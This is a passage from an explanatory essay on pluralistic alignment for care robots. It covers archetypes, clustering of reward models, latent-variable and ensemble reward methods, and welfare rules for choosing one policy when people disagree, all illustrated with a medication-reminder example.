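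against 0.60 for a single archetype at the overall mean of 0.51. But the whole shortfall falls on Carla. If the daughter's phone is off, a robot with her archetype will go on reminding when she thinks it should stop. Oddly, the single archetype ranks the options exactly as she does, and it is wrong about everyone else.

A mixture component is a hidden type that generates people's choices with some randomness. On this reading everyone belongs to one type, and the robot is merely unsure which. Suppose the safety type picks the safer of two options 75 per cent of the time, the autonomy type does so 15 per cent of the time, and both types are equally common. After $a$ safer choices and $b$ freer ones, the odds that someone is the safety type are

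$$\left(\frac{0.75}{0.15}\right)^{a} \left(\frac{0.25}{0.85}\right)^{b}$$

If Carla makes one choice of each kind, the probability that she is the safety type is 60 per cent. If she makes 20 choices, 11 of them safer, it rises to 99.9 per cent. This number measures the robot's confidence about her type, not how much she cares about safety. More choices increase that confidence without making the type describe her any better. The robot now predicts that she will choose the safer option 75 per cent of the time, but she does so 55 per cent of the time.

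### Archetypal analysis

The extreme reading comes from statistics. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, used it on six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army had collected to design face masks. Principal components, a standard way to summarise such data, gave patterns that matched no possible head, and in some of them the distance between two points was negative. Cutler and Breiman wanted a few "pure types" that could exist, such that every real head was close to a blend of them. (They call the blends mixtures, which has nothing to do with the hidden types above.)

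For data points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $p$ archetypes $z_1, \dots, z_p$, the method minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\| x_i - \sum_{k=1}^{p} s_{ik} z_k \Big\|^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad z_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{kj} x_j$$

The share $s_{ik}$ is how much of archetype $k$ goes into person $i$, and the weight $c_{kj}$ is how much of real person $j$ goes into archetype $k$. None of these numbers can be negative. The shares sum to one for each person, and the weights sum to one for each archetype. With one archetype ($p = 1$), the best choice is the mean. With more than one, Cutler and Breiman prove that a best set of archetypes lies on the outer edge of the data, as long as the edge has more points than there are archetypes.

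For the five people, the archetypes are Ana's weight of 0.90 and Eva's weight of 0.10. Carla's weight of 0.55 is a mix of 56 per cent Ana's and 44 per cent Eva's. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) contrasts clustering, which finds typical representatives, with archetypal analysis, which finds extreme ones.

An extreme can describe people well but make a poor policy. Suppose the robot can also wait ten minutes before calling the daughter, which scores 8 for safety and 5.5 for autonomy. Ana still prefers an immediate call, which scores 8.2 for her against 7.75 for waiting. Ben and Carla prefer the wait, as does the average member of their cluster. A robot that followed each person's nearest extreme would call immediately for all three. Cluster centres therefore seem the better basis for a robot's policies, while a designer can use the extremes to see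 the range of people those policies have to serve.

Extremes are also sensitive to unusual people. If a sixth person joins with a weight of 0.99, the safety extreme moves from 0.90 to 0.99, and Ana is no longer a pure type. The cluster centre moves only from 0.75 to 0.81. Alcacer and colleagues list outliers and the choice of how many archetypes to use among the method's open problems. With too many archetypes, a person's shares are no longer unique. With a third archetype at 0.50, for example, Carla could be described as the same blend of the two extremes as before, or as one-eighth the safety extreme and seven-eighths the middle archetype.

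Some methods for learning rewards also blend. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes one, PAL, that represents each user as a weighted combination of learned "preference prototypes", with weights that work like the shares above. Without negative weights, a blend can't oppose something that all its prototypes favour. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 users who often wanted opposite things. A model with one shared reward direction and no negative weights predicted their choices 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Allowing negative weights raised this to 89 per cent, and so did adding a second direction. So if people disagree about phone calls, a set of blended archetypes needs one that favours calls and one that opposes them.

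### Types from theory and types from data

A designer can base archetypes on psychological theories before collecting any data. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, starts from five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Neither list describes kinds of people, so the designer still has to choose profiles, such as one that puts security far above self-direction.

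Types from theory are easy to explain and to compare between homes. But using them assumes that the list contains what matters in a given home, and privacy, for example, is not one of Schwartz's ten values. There are also many lists. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a test suite that covers 44 inventories with 453 value dimensions in total. *VISPA* (2026) argues against relying on one framework or a small number of predefined communities, because either would collapse distinctions between people.

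Researchers can derive types from data without first listing kinds of people, but the types then depend on whom they asked, what they asked and how many groups they wanted. Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They scored about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on Schwartz's ten values, clustered a sample of 20,000, and assigned everyone else to the cluster of the most similar person in the sample. They settled on five archetypes, each containing between 10.5 and 37.1 per cent of respondents. They also describe the respondents as a broad, densely connected mass, so the borders between the archetypes are partly a choice.

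The archetypes' names can also be misleading. The paper's text describes the largest archetype, the "Curious Idealist", as high in stimulation and self-direction, but its table lists power, universalism and conformity as the top values. The "Driven Achiever" has a similar mismatch. A care agency that used these names to choose a robot's settings could easily choose the wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues report that countries differ mainly in how many people belong to each archetype, which would make it easier for a company to sell one robot everywhere. However, they decided in advance which of the ten values each survey question counts for or against. A question that means one thing in Spain and another in Japan would still count the same way in both, so their result can't show that the values themselves hold across cultures. The top two values of their largest archetype are power and universalism,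 which are on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. This may come from how they coded the questions, and it doesn't refute the circle, because testing that requires checking whether people who care more than average about power care less than average about universalism.

There is better evidence that values predict opinions. In a survey of 24,739 people, Spassena Koleva and colleagues (2012) could predict views on 20 divisive political issues better from the five moral foundations together than from any single one. But those were stated opinions, and someone's view of euthanasia may reveal little about whether they want a phone call when their mother skips a pill.

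The evidence is mixed on whether differences in people's values help predict their individual choices between chatbot answers. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's reward into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. On two large datasets of real people's preferences, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Their method could find personal differences that the researchers had planted, but they accept that it may have missed weaker ones. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, had more success with value profiles, written descriptions of the values that could explain a person's judgements. The profiles kept over 70 per cent of the predictive information in the judgements they were based on. A designer should therefore check that archetypes predict the choices a robot will face, rather than assume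 they do because people's values differ.

A language model would be a poor stand-in for the typical person, because most of the leading proprietary models that Zhang and colleagues list were closest to the rarest of the five archetypes.

### People who don't fit

Carla fits neither archetype well, and no set of weights fits someone who consistently wants the compromise, C. One remedy is to stop using archetypes for such people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes learning a set of reward features from everyone and then only a short list of weights for each individual, who doesn't have to explain their criteria. This would suit Carla but not the person who wants C, because the method still uses a weighted sum.

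A robot also needs enough answers from a person to learn individual weights. When Eldagla and colleagues adapted their model to new users from five comparisons each, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared reward alone. A robot might therefore start with an archetype for Carla and switch to her own weights once it has enough of her answers for those weights to predict new ones better than the archetype does.

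Other people change type with the situation. Suppose a woman gives safety a weight of 0.2 in the kitchen, where she has cooked for sixty years, and 0.8 when she is ill in bed. The average, 0.5, is too high in the kitchen and too low when she is ill. *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, by Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, argues that values are "situated": their meaning, their importance and how to act on them all depend on the person, the AI system and the circumstances. The function $\beta$ gives each person one fixed archetype, so the designer would have to make $\beta$ depend on the situation too, or define an archetype that includes the change, such as "leave me alone unless I'm ill".

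The number of possible patterns of switching between archetypes grows quickly with the number of situations. With two archetypes and ten situations, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Arzberger and colleagues don't ask for a separate solution to every situation, since many have a lot in common. It seems reasonable to distinguish the kitchen from the sickroom only if people want different things in each.

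The case is harder when two people use the same weights but mean different things by "respect". Suppose Farid and Grete each give safety and respect a weight of 0.5. To Farid, respect means accepting a refusal, so for respect he gives leaving after one reminder (A) a 9 and continuing to remind (C) a 3. Grete thinks that leaving after one reminder is dismissive and that patient persuasion shows respect, so she gives A a 2 and C an 8. For safety, both give A a 1 and C a 4.

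| | Utility of A | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|
| Farid | 5 | 3.5 |
| Grete | 1.5 | 6 |

Sorting people by weights alone would put them in the same archetype, and the robot would offend one of them whatever it did.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues again assume a shared grounding, and give medicine as an example of a field that has one. They can check the assumption with a score called coherence, which is 1 minus the average disagreement between the shared grounding and each person's own. If half the residents see respect as Farid does and half as Grete does, no shared ranking of A and C can have a coherence above 0.5 on that pair. The remedy is to give each group its own grounding, so that an archetype consists of a meaning and a weight for each value. The two groups' weights are then not directly comparable, because Farid's 0.5 and Grete's 0.5 measure the importance of different things.

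### The stereotyping objection

An archetype may correlate with a protected characteristic such as age, religion or disability. Suppose 70 per cent of residents over 80 are the safety type. A robot that assigns everyone over 80 to that type would treat the other 30 per cent as less independent than they are. Deleting age from the data doesn't fully solve this, since the archetype may still divide people largely by age.

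Critics can object that assigning people to archetypes is still stereotyping, even with better statistics. The woman who refuses her pill wants the robot to respond to her as an individual, but it responds according to what it has learned about people like her. The assignment can also be self-confirming. If the robot phones her daughter at every refusal, the woman never gets the chance to show that she would have taken the pill an hour later.

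The best reply to the objection that archetypes stereotype people is that a single pooled reward does too, because it treats everyone as the average person. The important things are what someone's assignment to an archetype is based on and how easily they can overturn it. Sorensen grouped people by the values their judgements suggested, and these groups were far more predictive than the same number of demographic groups. So a developer who has people's judgements has little reason to use their age or religion instead.

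The more confident a robot is at the start that a person fits an archetype, the more evidence it needs to abandon that assumption. With the hidden types described earlier, if the robot begins 70 per cent sure that a resident is the safety type, seeing the resident choose the freer option once lowers this to 41 per cent. If it begins 90 per cent sure, the same choice lowers this only to 73 per cent, and a second lowers it to 44. With a weaker starting assumption, the robot makes a few mistakes with people who do fit the type, but it stops treating everyone else as that type sooner.

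This reply is convincing when people can see and change their archetype. It is much weaker for someone with advanced dementia who can't answer the robot's questions, because somebody else then chooses the archetype, probably based on the person's age and diagnosis.

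## Learning a few representative rewards from many people

Suppose a care agency wants to offer two versions of its robot and to learn from residents' feedback what each should do. In the medicine example, using one policy for every home always leaves somebody badly off. If every robot calls the daughter at once (B), mean utility is 5.48, but the autonomy-minded 40 per cent get only 2.6. If policies can differ between homes, the autonomy-minded residents get a robot that leaves after one reminder (A), and everyone gets 7.4.

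This depends on people getting the right version. If a share $e$ of homes gets the wrong one, mean utility is $7.4 - 4.8e$, which is still higher than under the single policy if $e$ is below 40 per cent. But a safety-minded resident with the wrong robot gets 2.6, instead of the 7.4 she would get under the single policy. The algorithm therefore has to learn the rewards and match each person to one, and each task depends on the other.

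In an early example, *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014), Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues grouped recorded sequences of actions into human types and used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward for each type. The robot treated a new partner's type as a hidden part of the state and inferred it before or during the task. They used data from experiments with people and demonstrated the method on a small industrial robot, while most of the newer work has not done both.

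### Preference-based Reward Clustering

Kim and colleagues start from recorded trajectories and each user's good-or-bad labels on a small set of segments. Different users can label different segments. The deployer, here the care agency, decides the number of clusters $K$ in advance. Their method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), then has five steps:

1. A neural network called an encoder learns to describe each state and action by 128 numbers. It trains by predicting how the state will change next, using everyone's trajectories and nobody's labels, so a mislabelled clip can't distort it. The encoder then stays fixed.
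2. The program sets up $K$ reward models that take the encoder's output as their input.
3. It assigns each user to the cluster whose reward model best explains that user's labels.
4. It refits each reward model, mainly to the labels of its own members, and returns to step 3. The experiments used eight rounds.
5. It trains one policy for each cluster on the recorded data, scored by that cluster's reward model.

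In step 3, let $\mathcal{L}_{ik}$ be the probability that reward model $k$ gives to all of user $i$'s labels, and let $\rho_k$ be the assumed share of users in cluster $k$. The probability that user $i$ belongs to cluster $k$ is

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \mathcal{L}_{ik}}{\sum_{k'} \rho_{k'} \mathcal{L}_{ik'}}$$

Suppose one reward model gives a clip of a phone call an 80 per cent chance of being labelled "good" and a clip of the robot leaving a 30 per cent chance. A second model gives the call 30 per cent and the leaving 80 per cent. A resident labels the call bad and the leaving good. The probability of her two labels is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ under the first model and $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ under the second. If the two clusters have equal shares, she belongs to the second model's cluster with a probability of 90 per cent, and the program assigns her entirely to that cluster.

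Step 4 is the "leaky" update. When the program refits reward model $k$, it weights user $i$'s labels by

$$\omega_{ik} = \max(\mathbf{1}[\hat{z}_i = k],\, \nu)$$

where $\hat{z}_i$ is the user's assigned cluster, the bracket is 1 if that cluster is $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\nu$ is the leak. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.05, so each person counts fully in their own cluster and 5 per cent in every other. Without a leak, a cluster that briefly had two members would learn its reward from two people's labels, mistakes included, and the next round of assignments would rely on that reward. With a leak close to 1, every cluster would learn nearly the same thing.

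Kim and colleagues prove that no round lowers the method's objective, provided the assumed shares $\rho_k$ stay fixed. The objective therefore converges, but the method may not find the best grouping.

### Tests on scripted users

The experiments simulated both the people and the robots. The 30 users were formulas used to label the gaits of four bodies, called HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. A segment of 50 steps was labelled good if the user's weighted sum of three gait features exceeded 0.5. In the welfare tests, each user labelled 50 segments for Hopper and Walker2d and 100 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

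The researchers also repeated the tests with errors that altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. A scripted user might press the wrong button, skip a clip or give too much weight to a clip's last moments. Real people's mistakes can be less random. A resident who marks every phone call as good because her daughter is watching makes the same mistake each time, and a clustering program will treat it as a preference.

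Kim and colleagues measured the grouping with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. With two clusters, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternatives scored 0.62. With five, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had access to the three true features. That alternative estimated each user's weights separately and then grouped the estimates, so errors in the individual estimates made the groups worse.

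With accurate labels and three or five clusters, PREC also had the highest mean utility, Nash welfare and utility for the worst-off 30 per cent in all four tasks, beating both a pooled reward and individual rewards. Most of this lead remained with the label errors. The number of labels probably explains much of it. With 30 users giving 50 labels each, an individual reward is learned from 50 labels and the reward for one of five clusters from 300 on average. The pooled reward is learned from all 1,500, but they contradict each other.

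Kim and colleagues then removed the encoder's special training, the leak, or both. The table gives the utilities, averaged over runs with two, three and five clusters.

| Task | Mean utility, full method | Worst-off 30%, full method | Without leak | Without encoder training | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.565 | 0.545 | 0.555 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.146 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
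| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.553 | 0.510 | 0.564 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.364 | 0.425 | 0.188 |

The last four columns all show the worst-off 30 per cent. The full method came first everywhere. Kim and colleagues describe the version without either part as the weakest, but in HalfCheetah and Hopper the version with only the leak did worse, so the leak seems to depend on a good encoder. In Ant, scripted users needed a score of 0.5 to call a clip good, but even under the best method the worst-off users got only 0.165.

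The advantage of clusters shrinks as users give more labels. In another test on Hopper, PREC did much better than individual rewards when each user gave 10 to 50 labels. With 500 labels each, individual rewards had the highest mean utility and Nash welfare. The pooled reward gave the worst-off users the best or nearly the best results when labels were scarce, but those results fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user. An agency that has very few labels and cares most about its worst-off residents therefore has some reason to start with one policy.

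### The validation argument

Even with plenty of labels, a company may not want a thousand different policies. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration treats those meant for medical use as Class II prescription devices, with requirements that include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Learning a separate policy for each patient would make these requirements very hard to meet at scale. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, an earlier abstract on PREC, makes the same argument about robots in general. On this view, the choice of $K$ depends partly on how many policies the company can test, and stricter regulation lowers that number.

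The argument is convincing for an exoskeleton, because a bad gait can make someone fall. It is weaker when the policies vary in a simple, limited way. If robots differ only in how long they wait before calling the daughter, from five minutes to an hour, testers could check both extremes and several times in between, and would probably not need a trial for every home.

Testing the policies also doesn't show whether each resident has been assigned the right one. All five versions of a robot might be safe and well made, and a resident could still get one she hates. The agency would also have to stop refitting the rewards after testing, because new residents' labels would otherwise change the tested policies, but it could still move people between versions.

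### One set of value scores, several sets of weights

PREC doesn't label its clusters with descriptions such as "safety first", so an agency would have to watch the robots to find out what each reward favours. The 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues is easier to inspect because everyone shares one learned reward vector and each cluster has its own weights on the values.

Each person compares each pair of trajectories once for each value and once overall. For the care robot, a resident would say which of two evenings was safer, which gave the woman more control and which the resident preferred overall. The answers about single values train the shared reward vector, and the overall answers train the weights and determine the clusters.

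The program starts with a fixed set of comparisons and learns until its accuracy on both kinds of answer reaches 85 per cent. During this stage it sometimes adds or removes a cluster at random, because alternating between assigning people to clusters and refitting can get stuck. The agent then begins to act. Every few hundred steps, the program shows pairs of recent trajectories to a random sample of people, reassigns people to clusters, and adjusts the reward vector and the weights. Meanwhile, it trains a single policy network that takes the weights as input, so the same network can act for every cluster.

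Coherence, representativeness and conciseness, the three scores introduced with archetypes, guide the learning. The program puts coherence first. Given the best reward vector it can find, it then chooses the clusters and weights to minimise

$$\Gamma = \frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

This order matters because a program designed only to predict overall preferences could do so by distorting what "safety" means. The implementation raises a penalty on errors about a value whenever that value's coherence drops below its best level so far.

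### Firefighters and cars

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. The firefighter task again uses the values of professionalism and proximity, this time with 15 agents who share five value systems. In the other task, a car crosses a grid of roads. The values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps), and 28 agents share 14 value systems. They ran everything ten times and compared the method with one that learns clusters from the fixed comparisons only, and another that collects new comparisons but doesn't use clusters until training is over.

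| Task | Method | Representativeness | Coherence for each value | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | New method | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.049 |
| Firefighter | Clusters afterwards | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 0.067 |
| Firefighter | Fixed comparisons | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 0.163 |
| Car | New method | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 0.044 |
| Car | Clusters afterwards | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 0.031 |
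| Car | Fixed comparisons | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 0.051 |

The new method produced four or five clusters for the firefighters and four to six for the cars. In the car task, about five sets of weights represented 14 value systems and still predicted 91 per cent of preferences.

The most useful result for robotics is that a reward can predict preferences well and still train bad policies. In the firefighter task, the method with fixed comparisons predicted 91.5 per cent of preferences, but the policies trained on its rewards lost about 47 units of utility in the worst case, compared with about 0.2 for the new method. A reward that ranks recorded trajectories correctly can still be badly wrong about unrecorded behaviour, which training a policy tends to produce. A care agency should therefore collect labels on what its trained robots do before it trusts a reward that fits the old clips.

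The new method had problems too. On average, only 47 per cent of the firefighter clusters had a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, although the rest were close. Two clusters sometimes ended up with the same policy, and results varied between runs.

It also required an enormous number of answers. Under the settings listed for the firefighter test, 11 of the 15 agents judge 300 pairs each in every one of 400 rounds. That averages 88,000 pairs per agent, with three questions about each pair. At four seconds an answer, a real person would need nearly 300 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that real use requires fewer questions.

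Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied the earlier version of the method to real data on people's choices between train routes. They examined whether the learned value systems reflected the purpose of a trip, such as shopping or business. Each of those was a single choice, whereas a care robot has to act many times in an evening.

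### Do people agree on what the values mean?

The shared reward vector assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that nobody could compare people's value systems without this agreement. Their argument explains why a researcher would want the assumption to be true, but it isn't evidence for the assumption.

The two simulations can't provide that evidence, because the researchers gave all the agents the same grounding. Coherence in these tests measures only how well the program learned a meaning that all the agents shared. Even so, coherence for comfort in the car task was only 0.748. If a care home got the same score for "respect", the agency couldn't tell whether the program had learned a shared meaning badly or a quarter of the residents meant something else by the word.

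A high score can hide disagreement as well. Suppose 90 of 100 residents agree on what respect means and the other ten mean the exact opposite. A reward vector that matches the majority perfectly has a coherence of 0.90, higher than any in the car task. The agency could detect this by calculating coherence for each person. If everybody scores about 0.75, the model is probably poor. If most people score close to 1 and a few close to 0, those few mean something different by respect.

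PREC doesn't need the assumption. Farid and Grete, who disagree about what respect means, would label the same clips differently and could end up in different clusters. PREC could also give a cluster to people who want the compromise, C, because its rewards needn't be weighted sums. The experiments didn't test this, since every scripted user's reward was a weighted sum. However, the agency can't tell whether people in two different clusters disagree about how important respect is or about what it means. That matters if a nurse has to explain to Grete why her robot keeps leaving.

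### A continuous setting for each user

Carla, whose weight of 0.55 on safety lay between the two archetypes, might prefer not to be put in a cluster. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes in people's kitchens, where each person has their own idea of where things belong. The method describes each user by a latent variable $z$, a list of numbers that the program infers from the user's answers. Both the reward $r(s, z)$ and the policy take $z$ as an input, so one network can behave differently for each user.

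An encoder reads several comparisons by the same user and returns a probability distribution $q(z)$ over what that user might be like. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is larger when $z$ helps to predict the user's choice $y$ between states $s_A$ and $s_B$. The second penalizes moving away from $p(z)$, the distribution assumed before the user has answered anything, which stops the program from drawing a very specific conclusion from two or three answers. The method needs a record of which answers came from the same person, but no information about the user's age or background.

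Because $q(z)$ measures the program's uncertainty, the robot can pick the question that should be most informative. With Carla, it might skip the cases that all safety-minded people answer the same way and ask about one where her answer is hard to predict.

Comparisons show only the differences between rewards, so the learned rewards may be far larger for one user than for another, which makes it hard to train one policy for both. Poddar and colleagues use a classifier on pairs to keep the rewards within bounds. Their method improved task performance in three simulated robotics environments and outperformed existing methods by 10 to 25 per cent in two language tasks.

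Kim and colleagues found that a version of this method did worse than clusters, which they attribute to having too few labels to determine $z$ well. That seems plausible, but they had also changed the method considerably, for example by replacing comparisons with good-or-bad labels. The result is better evidence about the effects of sparse data than about the original design.

A continuous variable also makes validation harder, since $z$ can take infinitely many values and each may produce a different policy. A company could allow only a few tested values of $z$, but that would group people into clusters again.

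### Rewards from anonymous votes

Clustering and latent variables both need to know who gave each label. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, manage without this. They learn an ensemble, a small set of rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to one, and let the rewards vote. In situation $x$, the share of the vote for option $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

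$$\hat{p}(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(x, y_1) > r_j(x, y_2)]$$

The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between this share and the true share of people, $p^*$, is at most $\varepsilon$. In the medicine example, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated if it consists of one reward that ranks the options as the safety-minded do, with weight 0.6, and one that ranks them as the autonomy-minded do, with weight 0.4. A single reward can only give a share of 0 or 1, so on a question that splits people 60 to 40 its squared error is at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

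The program builds the ensemble by first training one reward on the vote shares. It then trains each new reward on the error that the previous ones left, and readjusts the weights. Halpern and colleagues trained eight rewards on each of four datasets of judgements about chatbot answers. People made the judgements in three of the datasets, and models made them in the fourth. On new prompts, two to four rewards had a lower error than the best possible single reward, and the gains tapered off at around six.

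A calibrated ensemble can match the vote split on every question and still represent nobody. Suppose half the residents want spoken reminders and a quick phone call, and the other half want silent reminders and no call, so each question splits 50 to 50. An ensemble of two rewards, one favouring speech without calls and the other favouring silence with calls, would reproduce both splits exactly. But a robot trained on either reward would get one thing wrong in every home. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares, so no method can recover the real groups from anonymous votes.

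This matters a great deal for an agency that wants to give each resident a suitable robot, though it may not matter much for a chatbot that presents a range of views. The agency's case is another reason to record which labels came from the same person.

### Choosing the number of types

Kim and colleagues let the deployer choose $K$. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues intend the index $\Gamma$ to help their program find the number automatically.

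For the five invented people from the discussion of archetypes, two archetypes give a representativeness of 0.93. Conciseness is 1 because the two archetypes rank every pair of options differently. Together these give a $\Gamma$ of 0.03. Adding a third archetype for Carla raises representativeness to 1 and lowers $\Gamma$ to 0. But $\Gamma$ is also 0 if all five people get their own archetypes, even though Ana and Ben rank the options identically, as do Dev and Eva, so the index doesn't favor three archetypes over five once everyone is perfectly represented.

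Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose this version of the index to prioritize representativeness, and they concede that their algorithm doesn't reliably keep the number of clusters low. To partly address this, the algorithm merges two clusters if each weight differs between them by about 0.05 or less. It wouldn't merge Ana with Ben, whose weights differ by 0.1.

It may make more sense to count policies. In the medicine example, anyone who puts a weight above 0.5 on safety likes B best and anyone who puts a weight below 0.5 on it likes A best, so two policies give all five people their favourite. Carla needs a third policy only for evenings when her daughter can't be reached. An agency could merge any two types whose robots would behave the same way in every situation it expects.

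As another check, Halpern and colleagues suggest adding rewards until the error on held-out comparisons stops falling, and an agency could do the same with clusters. They also prove that the number of rewards an ensemble needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. This is because an ensemble made of the rewards of $k$ randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of $p^*(1-p^*)/k$ on a question, which is never more than $1/(4k)$. So 25 people are enough for an error of 0.01, however large the population is.

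Halpern and colleagues also prefer small ensembles on principle because they worry that extreme personalisation would reinforce biases and create echo chambers. This worry applies more to a chatbot that discusses politics than to a robot that hands out tablets.

### What happens to small minorities

A random sample of 25 people has a 28 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. The calibration error would hardly reveal the omission, because leaving the group out adds only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the squared error on a question where it disagrees with everyone else. Representativeness has a similar weakness because it averages over people. If the robot is wrong on every pair for 3 per cent of people, representativeness falls by only 0.03.

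Some methods remove unusual views on purpose. Halpern and colleagues define an outlier as a reward that disagrees with people much more often than the best single reward does, and they prove that outliers can be removed without making calibration much worse. They want to exclude rewards that would endorse behaviour most people strongly reject. But the test measures how often a reward disagrees with people, not whether it would do harm. Suppose 95 per cent of residents always agree with each other and 5 per cent always want the opposite, perhaps because they never want the robot to report anything to their families. The best single reward disagrees with a random resident 5 per cent of the time, and the minority's reward does so 95 per cent of the time, or 19 times as often. A rule that removed any reward that disagreed more than 11 times as often as the best one would remove the minority's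 reward, although wanting privacy from one's family is hardly extreme.

The leak in PREC also works against small groups. If a cluster contains a share $s$ of the users and everyone gives the same number of labels, outsiders supply a fraction

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-s)}{s + 0.05\,(1-s)}$$

of the total weight in its reward. For a cluster with half the users this is about 5 per cent, and for one with a tenth of them it is 31 per cent. Below roughly 5 per cent of users, outsiders have more weight than the members do. One dissenter among 30 residents would get a reward based 59 per cent on other people's labels, even with a cluster to herself. A smaller leak would help her, at the cost of making her reward more sensitive to her own mistakes.

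Adding more clusters won't necessarily help, because the program may just divide the majority more finely. An agency would do better to check how well each resident's robot predicts that resident's own labels and to look at the lowest scores individually. If too few people share a low-scoring resident's preferences to train a reward, a nurse could still set a simple rule by hand, such as never phoning the family about a vitamin tablet.

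## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

Offering several versions of a robot doesn't help when the people who disagree share one. If the woman refuses her pill, the robot in her kitchen either phones her daughter or doesn't, and everyone involved has to live with the result. Suppose ten people have a stake in what it does, including the woman, her relatives and the care staff. Six are safety-minded and four are autonomy-minded, with the utilities from the medicine example. The three welfare functions then give these scores:

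| Option | Safety-minded (6) | Autonomy-minded (4) | Mean | Worst-off | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: remind once and leave | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.52 | 2.6 | 3.95 |
| B: call the daughter at once | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5.48 | 2.6 | 4.87 |
| C: keep reminding, call later | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B is best by both the mean and the geometric mean, and C is best by the worst-off rule. Changing the size of the groups would never make C best by either mean, because the better of A and B always has a mean of at least 5 and a geometric mean of at least 4.38. The only argument for C is therefore concern for whoever does worst. Acting on that concern lowers the total considerably here, since moving from B to C means six people lose 3.4 units each and four people gain 1.4 each.

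### Before and after a coin toss

The robot could also toss a fair coin between A and B. Before the toss, everyone has an expected utility of 5, which is more than C offers. After the toss, one group has 7.4 and the other has 2.6. A designer who applies the worst-off rule to expected utilities would therefore choose the toss over C, while one who applies it to final utilities would choose C.

The toss has a mean of 5 at either point, so B still ranks higher by that measure. The geometric mean of what people expect from the toss is also 5, slightly above B's 4.87. This geometric mean is higher still if the robot calls with a probability of 71 per cent, because the two groups then expect 6 and 4, in proportion to their sizes.

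A toss can be fair to the losers even though it leaves them with 2.6. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* defends some randomness in automated decisions, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, people who value autonomy have a claim, and a robot that always does B gives that claim no weight.

If the woman refuses her pill every week, the robot can alternate between A and B, and both groups get an average of 5 without relying on chance. The coin toss is harder to defend for a one-off decision, such as whether to tell the daughter about a diagnosis her mother has kept private. The mother might reasonably say that having had a 50 per cent chance of keeping it private is no consolation.

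### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Nothing in people's preferences guarantees that a utility of 4 means the same for everyone. If someone's utilities all double, or all rise by 10, that person still ranks every option and every gamble in the same order. But the group's choice can change:

| Rule | Original utilities | Autonomy-minded utilities doubled | 10 added to safety-minded utilities |
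|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | B | A | B |
| Worst-off | C | B | A |
| Geometric mean | B | B | A |

The mean needs a common unit, so that a gain of 1 counts the same whoever gets it, but not a common zero. The worst-off rule needs comparable levels, because it depends on who is worse off than whom. The geometric mean needs no common unit, but each person's zero has to be a meaningful baseline, such as life with the robot switched off.

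A designer could rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. This makes the calculation possible, but it assumes that a neighbour who hardly cares has as much at stake as the woman herself.

### Arrow's theorem

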